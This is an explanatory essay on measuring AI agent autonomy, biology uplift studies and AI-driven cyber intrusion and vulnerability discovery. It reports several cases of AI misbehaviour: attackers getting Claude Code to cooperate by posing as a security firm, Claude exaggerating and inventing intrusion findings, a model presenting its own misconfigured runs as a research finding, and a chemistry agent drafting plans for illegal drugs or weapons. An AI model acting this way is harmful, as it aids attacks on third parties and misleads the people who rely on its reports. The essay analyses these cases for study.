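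Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. New users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from checking every step in advance to watching for trouble. This is plausible, because someone who has just approved a step has little reason to interrupt it. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Interrupting also only works if the user is watching the screen and the agent's last step can be undone, and code changes can be undone more often than payments.

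Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% and tried to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, so nearly half were about what the user wanted. It sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%.

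Anthropic could see only individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. But agents make many calls, and if irreversible actions occurred at random at that rate, more than half of all jobs with 100 calls would include at least one.

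People were also involved less often in harder work, taking part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic also often couldn't tell whether an action was real. For example, it doesn't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades that made up one group of high-autonomy calls.

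Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells agents, but the company's data support the view that people stop approving actions individually when they face a long series of approvals.

Businesses that deploy agents seem more cautious than programmers working on their own code. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent under that limit could book a restaurant table, but it would have to stop many times during a day-long programming job.

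More recent data show heavier use. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This figure doesn't show how much of that use people supervise, because a user could be reading every line the agent writes or attending a meeting while it runs.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes scoring the code of an agent's scaffold without running the agent. This is cheaper than watching agents work, and safer if the agent is dangerous. The code can show whether an agent has to ask permission, but not whether people read its requests before approving them.

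### Knowing a field and acting in it

The concentration of use in software could mean that agents are weak elsewhere, or only that people in other fields haven't tried them much. To tell which, it helps to separate three abilities: answering a field's questions correctly, getting results with its tools, and completing a single task that draws on several fields, such as an experiment that needs programming, statistics and a sense of which result matters.

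There is strong evidence that AI systems have knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. But the organisers choose the problems and define them precisely, so a model that can solve them may still be poor at deciding which problems are worth solving.

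In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or reason about physical space. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses.

Agents can work across many fields most easily where the work happens on a screen. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data and test a website, all by operating ordinary software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. One model can do all these jobs, but a business would still have to find and correct its failures.

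Robots are a harder test, because very little of a language model's training involves moving a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

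That is impressive for a model whose developer didn't build it to control this robot, and because the scenes had changed, it couldn't just replay what had worked during practice. But the total doesn't show how general the skill is. A score of 61 could come from about six successes on every task, or from near-perfect results on six tasks and near-total failure on the other four.

How well a model can operate a robot also depends heavily on how the two are connected. In Anthropic's robotics experiments, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to handle movement, and could then complete real navigation and manipulation tasks. The evidence supports the claim that agents can act in many fields, provided someone has built a suitable connection, but they succeed less consistently at this than at answering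 exam-like questions.

### Combining fields in one task

Epoch AI tested models on its own ordinary work, which ranges from designing graphics to planning research projects. The October round used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

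A score of 65% doesn't mean the model did 65% of the job. The requirements that models met may have been the easier ones, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra could write the code and describe the results, but it didn't connect the missing answers with its own choice of settings, which an experienced researcher would probably have suspected first.

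Newer models scored higher, but the overall conclusion changed little. In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to judge when it is finished.

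This result is good evidence that the tasks in the test are hard for AI, but not that AI can do none of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove every task that models master, models will fail all the remaining ones, however much they improve.

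Longer research projects show a similar pattern. R&D World describes an experiment in which agents worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They competently reviewed literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

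Both sets of results suggest that combining fields is the weakest of the three abilities, but they don't isolate it cleanly, since some of Epoch's tasks went wrong within a single field. Fable 5.1, for example, designed a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of the house style. A lack of judgment may explain more of these failures than difficulty moving between fields. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. A game also requires many interdependent decisions, but it has fixed rules and a clear winner.

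### Why one rating misleads

A single score for a model averages over all this. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Someone who chose a model for programming by its overall score would therefore have chosen the one that scored lower in software engineering. The overall scores also change. Epoch's October newsletter put Fable 5.1 at 166, a change as large as the gap between the two models.

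The ranking also depends on how much each field counts. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in software, while model B scores 70 and 65. If the two fields count equally, A ranks first by 70 to 67.5. If software counts for 70% of the total, B ranks first by 66.5 to 62.

Every broad benchmark involves choosing which fields to cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, yet call it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, a choice that suits an investor but serves a town council poorly.

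A good average across benchmarks also does not guarantee good work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own tasks. Averages are even less useful for judging dual use, because a person planning harm may need only one ability. A model with a middling overall score could be excellent at it, and the developer would find out only by testing for it separately.

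## 2023 to 2026: help with biology and chemistry, from answers to laboratory work

Early worries about chatbots and dangerous science were mostly about information, though libraries and search engines already supply plenty of it. An agent can also plan an experiment, work out why it failed and, with the right equipment, run it again. Chemists who wanted this help themselves published two such agents within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023.

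### Agents in the chemistry laboratory

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent later named Coscientist. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read the manuals of laboratory equipment, run code and send instructions to a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Like other agents, Coscientist used the result of each action to choose the next. When a program for the robot failed, for example, it looked up the manual and corrected its code.

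Coscientist carried out two standard types of reaction for joining molecules. People still handled the starting chemicals and solvents, so *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) calls the work semi-automated.

Boiko and colleagues also tested the agent's dual-use risk with 11 requests to make illegal drugs or chemical weapons. It produced a plan for four of them. In most of the other cases, it refused only after identifying the substance through a web search. The test measured whether the agent would comply more than how skilled it was, since nobody carried out the plans or established that they would work.

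The second agent, ChemCrow, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools that chemists had designed for jobs such as searching the literature and predicting reaction outcomes. It planned how to synthesize an insect repellent and three catalysts, which a robotic laboratory then produced. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, found that GPT-4, when used as a judge, could not tell ChemCrow's answers from clearly wrong ones that GPT-4 had written without tools. A person who knows no chemistry would presumably have the same difficulty, and this problem recurs in the later studies of novices.

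### Laboratories that a model directs

By 2026 a model could direct experiments on a much larger scale. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs by remote control. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins in mixtures that contain the protein-making machinery from cells, without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, software checked that the robots could physically make them, and the robots ran the batch and returned the measurements. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

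The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that a gram of protein cost 40% less than in the best earlier result. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it beat that result within three rounds and two months. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a mixture that produced 27% more protein per litre. If both figures describe the same mixture, a litre of it cost about 24% less.

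A laboratory with a fixed budget could now make two-thirds more protein to test, which matters because many medicines, diagnostic tests and industrial enzymes are proteins. But the result covers one protein in one system, and people still had to handle reagents and improve the procedures. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the previous record, not with scientists or an ordinary search algorithm that had the same robots, so some of the improvement may come from being able to run 36,000 reactions.

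OpenAI acknowledges that the work may have implications for biosecurity. A robotic laboratory replaces some of the manual skill a person would otherwise have to learn, whatever the purpose of the experiment. But the company that owns the robots can see what its customers ask for.

AI also helps with discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents in its biology laboratory had found an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the company's description of the discovery as led by Claude proved controversial.

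Researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The report, by Codreanu and colleagues, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

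One reason may be that models are poor at deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the scoring criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent would lose points for a good experiment that the scientists did not choose. Still, the results are similar to those of Epoch AI's tests, where models could do the steps but often misjudged what mattered.

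### What an uplift study compares

Uplift is the difference between how well people do with a model and without it, so the model's own score does not measure it. Designing an uplift study requires four choices.

- The comparison group. Usually these people have the internet but no AI. If they had only a textbook, the same model would seem to help far more.
- The participants. Novices have the most to learn, but experts start closer to the goal, so a smaller improvement might matter more.
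- The stand-in task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs some of the same skills. It always leaves something out.
- The outcome. This could be an expert's rating of a written plan, the share of questions answered correctly or a finished product in a test tube.

The same result can also seem large or small depending on how researchers express it. If AI help raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the rate triples, but 97 people in 100 still fail.

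### The first studies, and a test that experts found hard

In the earliest exercise, in 2023, Soice and colleagues at MIT gave students without scientific training an hour with chatbots to see how much they could learn about pandemic threats. The chatbots supplied relevant material, but no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots had added.

Two studies in early 2024 corrected this. At the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 12 teams of three plan a fictional biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, and others also used one of two language models. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly lower.

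OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. With GPT-4, the accuracy of written answers rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 without its usual refusals. RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, which may have hidden some of what the models could do.

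The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 suggested that models had since improved a great deal. Götting and colleagues wrote questions about practical problems in virology laboratories that are hard to answer with a web search. Experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

The test gives credit only if someone identifies every correct statement in a list, so it exaggerates differences, as the arithmetic tests of GPT-3 did. If a list has six statements and errors are independent, a score of 22% corresponds to judging 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 44% to judging 87%. The lead is smaller per statement than in the test scores, although a single mistake can ruin an experiment.

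It is also a test of knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses it to assess a newer model, notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether anyone could complete an act of misuse. By August 2026, many biology tests were no longer useful for telling models apart. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are in theory the most relevant to real risks.

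### Novices at a computer

A model that answers an expert's question well may be less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written biology tests, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, each working either with AI or with only the internet. The longest took up to 13 hours.

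The novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts scored 31%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may somewhat overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

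Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. That is still a large effect, although much of it depends on ten people.

Models working alone usually did better than people using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models scored 49% and novices who could consult them scored 25%. Some novices evidently rejected good answers or failed to get them from the models.

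One long virology task showed no benefit at all. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need for a model that could find and explain the literature. (An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also complicate this result.)

In the study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, but that seems too strong. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a model may have had no reason to refuse many of these questions. The figure is better evidence that safeguards let people learn a lot of sensitive but legitimate biology.

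### Novices at the bench

The largest test of practical work took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

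Three core tasks represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

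Most forecasters had expected a clear benefit. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
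| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn.

With so few successes, the trial was too small to rule out much. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like this would detect a true doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, so they also looked at partial progress. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so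 it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lowered their opinion of how much it was helping, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### Why the two kinds of study differ

The computer study found a large benefit, while the laboratory trial found little. Part of the difference is statistical, because the trial could have missed a real effect. But the trial's combined estimate makes a fourfold improvement in a typical task unlikely, so the two studies probably also measured different things.

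The studies differ in what the comparison group could do without AI. The Virology Capabilities Test deliberately uses questions that people have little chance of answering with only the internet. The trial used standard laboratory techniques, which anyone can watch on video. The result of Zhang and colleagues' long virology task is consistent with this, since the benefit of AI disappeared once everyone had the right paper.

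A second difference is that a wrong answer on a written test only lowers the score, while someone in a laboratory might spend a week acting on it before the experiment fails, and then not know which step caused the failure. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined these mistakes for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 had completed it, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. However, laboratory notebooks showed that many people had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, so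 the
success rate was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

People who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways too, so their 41% success rate might not hold for the rest. If it did, perfect advice on this step for all 60 people who requested materials would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current systems. But the finding doesn't show that novices using those systems would succeed, because the researchers tested only the advice and didn't test people acting on it.

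Laboratory trials are always likely to be out of date. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that companies launched four leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% with AI, but they had been badly wrong about the first trial.

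Anthropic reported in 2026 that 33 biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written exercises with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully viable. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't show whether AI would also help such experts in the laboratory. Experts can recognise bad advice and already have many of the manual skills that novices lack, so AI could help them more with practical work.

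### Skill, materials and the rest of the process

Sceptics argue that even a successful laboratory trial would be weak evidence that AI can help people make weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, bases this argument on "tacit knowledge", the skills and habits that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Individuals hold some of this knowledge, but the rest exists only in teams that have worked together. A model trained on text can give a novice instructions, but the novice can't judge whether they are right or adapt them to different equipment.

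The main example is a Soviet production site in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a biological weapon designed by a Russian institute, even though it had detailed protocols and samples. Its staff succeeded only after the designers came to work alongside them, and after three more years of adapting the process to local conditions.

Ouagrham-Gormley adds that making a biological agent is only an early stage. The later stages need different skills, and a failure at any of them can ruin the project. Covert groups must also get equipment and materials without attracting attention. Export controls force them to buy from several sources, and the parts may not work well together. The Active Site trial left all of this out, because its participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory.

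Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience, but they argue that some dangerous work needs only the basics. More than 130,000 people earn degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States each year, so the basic skills are not rare.

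The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that Active Site had expected to be hard for the same reasons the sceptics give. Yet only about one person in 17 completed all three core tasks, despite having free materials and eight weeks to practise. Jia and colleagues seem right that inexperience alone is a weak defence, since it fades with practice. The sceptics' point about integrating many stages is harder to answer, and no published uplift study has tested it.

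Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The forecasters' median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI increased novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

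### Precautions in 2025

Two companies had to make decisions before most of this evidence existed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy requires such protections unless it has determined that a model is far enough below a set level of capability. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had reached that level. It later explained that, because test results were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic scientific backgrounds.

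OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent and in August with GPT-5. Its threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but chose a precautionary approach. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point to Fortune (2025).

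The companies had found that their tests could no longer show the models to be safe, though many people took these announcements to mean that they had found the models to be dangerous. Earlier models had scored below experts on biology tests, which was a good reason to think they couldn't help much. Once models outscored the experts, that reason no longer held, but a high score still didn't prove that a novice could use the answers to do harm.

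A precaution can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. For example, protections that cost $10 million are worth buying if they reduce the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. So a company's decision to buy them is very weak evidence of how probable it thinks the catastrophe is. Besides costing money, stricter protections also block some legitimate questions from scientists.

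Participants in the Active Site trial had access to Claude Opus 4 throughout and to GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The results make it less likely that those models gave novices a lot of practical help. They don't show that the companies were wrong to act, because the trial had not begun in May and even its final results could not rule out a doubling of success.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* summarises a September 2026 report in which Anthropic describes several attempts by researchers to use its models for biology work with possible dual uses. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case.

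## 2025 and 2026: the same agents attack and repair software

To find a flaw in a program, an agent reads the code, looks for situations the programmer didn't plan for, and tries them out on a copy. This work is the same whether the user is a maintainer who wants to write a patch, which corrects the code, or an intruder who wants to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get into someone else's computer. Maintainers often want to see a working exploit too, because it proves that the flaw is serious.

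Dual use is clearer in software than anywhere else, partly because knowing how to do something is so close to being able to do it. Most of the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had the right materials and still failed. A coding agent, by contrast, needs no materials or manual skill. Developers already train it to read, write, run and correct code. A company could hardly remove a model's ability to find flaws without also making it worse at debugging.

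Models can find flaws that ordinary testing tools miss. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its own unwritten rules without crashing, as when an online shop refunds the same order twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This makes the search easier for small teams of volunteers and criminals alike.

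### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described attackers who had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes. The attackers got into only a small number of the targets.

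Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, and collected and sorted data. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each intrusion. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Real firms run these tests with their clients' permission, and would make similar requests of an agent.

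The 80% to 90% figure measures the agent's share of the work and probably overstates its independence. If an intrusion takes 1,000 actions and people perform only the 100 that decide whom to attack and when to go further, the agent has done 90% of the work without making the most important decisions.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The intruders therefore had to check its results, much as Epoch AI's staff had to check the research that models did for them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

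Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders normally share, so nobody could look for the same intruders or check the account. Anthropic also sells AI for defence, which a frightening report helps to advertise.

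These complaints are fair, since both the percentage and the attribution rest mainly on one company's word. The more general claim, that an agent can carry out most stages of an intrusion, became easier to believe the following year, when people outside the company tested a stronger model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. When a user asked, it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's developers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (brontosaurusrex, 2026), was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. Experts had presumably had many chances to notice the bug in that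 time, so the model was doing more than repeating what people had written about it.

Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and combine these into complete attacks. A flaw is less urgent to fix when nobody knows how to exploit it, as PHP's maintainers believed about one of theirs until August. An agent that can both find and exploit flaws takes away that extra time. On CyberGym, a test of whether agents can exploit real flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so the failure rate fell by about half.

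Whether this change was sudden is partly a matter of judgment. Cheng and colleagues call it a step change. The policy institute IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, also considers the advance significant but sees it as part of an accelerating trend, because models already had sophisticated abilities in 2025 and Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February.

The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarise its results:

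- Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
- It was the first model to complete a simulated intrusion of 32 steps from start to finish. Without error recovery, even odds of this require about 98% reliability per step.
- It struggled against a hardened system with active defenders.

The third result is important for judging the other two. A practice system does not react when the agent makes a mistake, while a real security team may notice the mistake, shut the agent out and fix the flaw. So the tests show what the model could do to the many organisations that don't monitor their systems.

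Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing rather than releasing the model to the public, so that members could repair important software first. The group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic added another 150 organisations in 15 countries. By autumn, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026).

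This plan depends on defenders finding and repairing the flaws before attackers get a model that can find them too, and defenders may not have long. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. About four months later, on 11 August, a security firm reported one of the most serious flaws of the year, which it had found using only generally available models.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaw was in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Its maintainers had seen signs of the problem in 2024, when a developer noticed during an outside security review that PHP could mishandle its memory in rare circumstances. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking the many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation's *Today's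 PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls "a structural failure".

The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026, funded by OpenAI and using its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve days later, Calif reported that an attacker could use the old problem to take control of a web server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, followed on 24 August after using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

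*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif said knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. Claude Mythos had scanned PHP earlier in the year, but the PHP Foundation made the fix its top priority only after the August reports. AI seems to have mattered most in showing that a known oddity was dangerous, which was where the maintainers had been stuck.

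The maintainers planned to release patches for this flaw and a related one on 22 October. They kept the flaws secret until then, which is normal practice, since publishing details before a patch exists helps mainly attackers. The secret came out two days early:

- On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deleted the original.
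- A forum user also broke the embargo without knowing that there was one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
- Early on 21 October the software company Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, published software that contained it. Anyone could now study the repair while most PHP users were still waiting.

PHP released the patches later that day. British and European Union cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline, and hundreds of websites became unavailable. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access.

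Accounts of what attackers did next differ, partly because they count different things. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of exploitation to justify publishing early, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that these reports do not hold up. An attempt may also fail. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that several supposed exploits circulated online on 20 October and that the PHP Foundation found none that worked.

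By 26 October attackers had exploited decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The security commentator Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of a real breach and thought the flaws were very hard to exploit. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that a group linked to North Korea was quietly scanning 216 servers, including those of banks, airports and government agencies. The company that discovered the scanning had not confirmed any mass compromise, and another security company withdrew its claim of an attack on a European agency.

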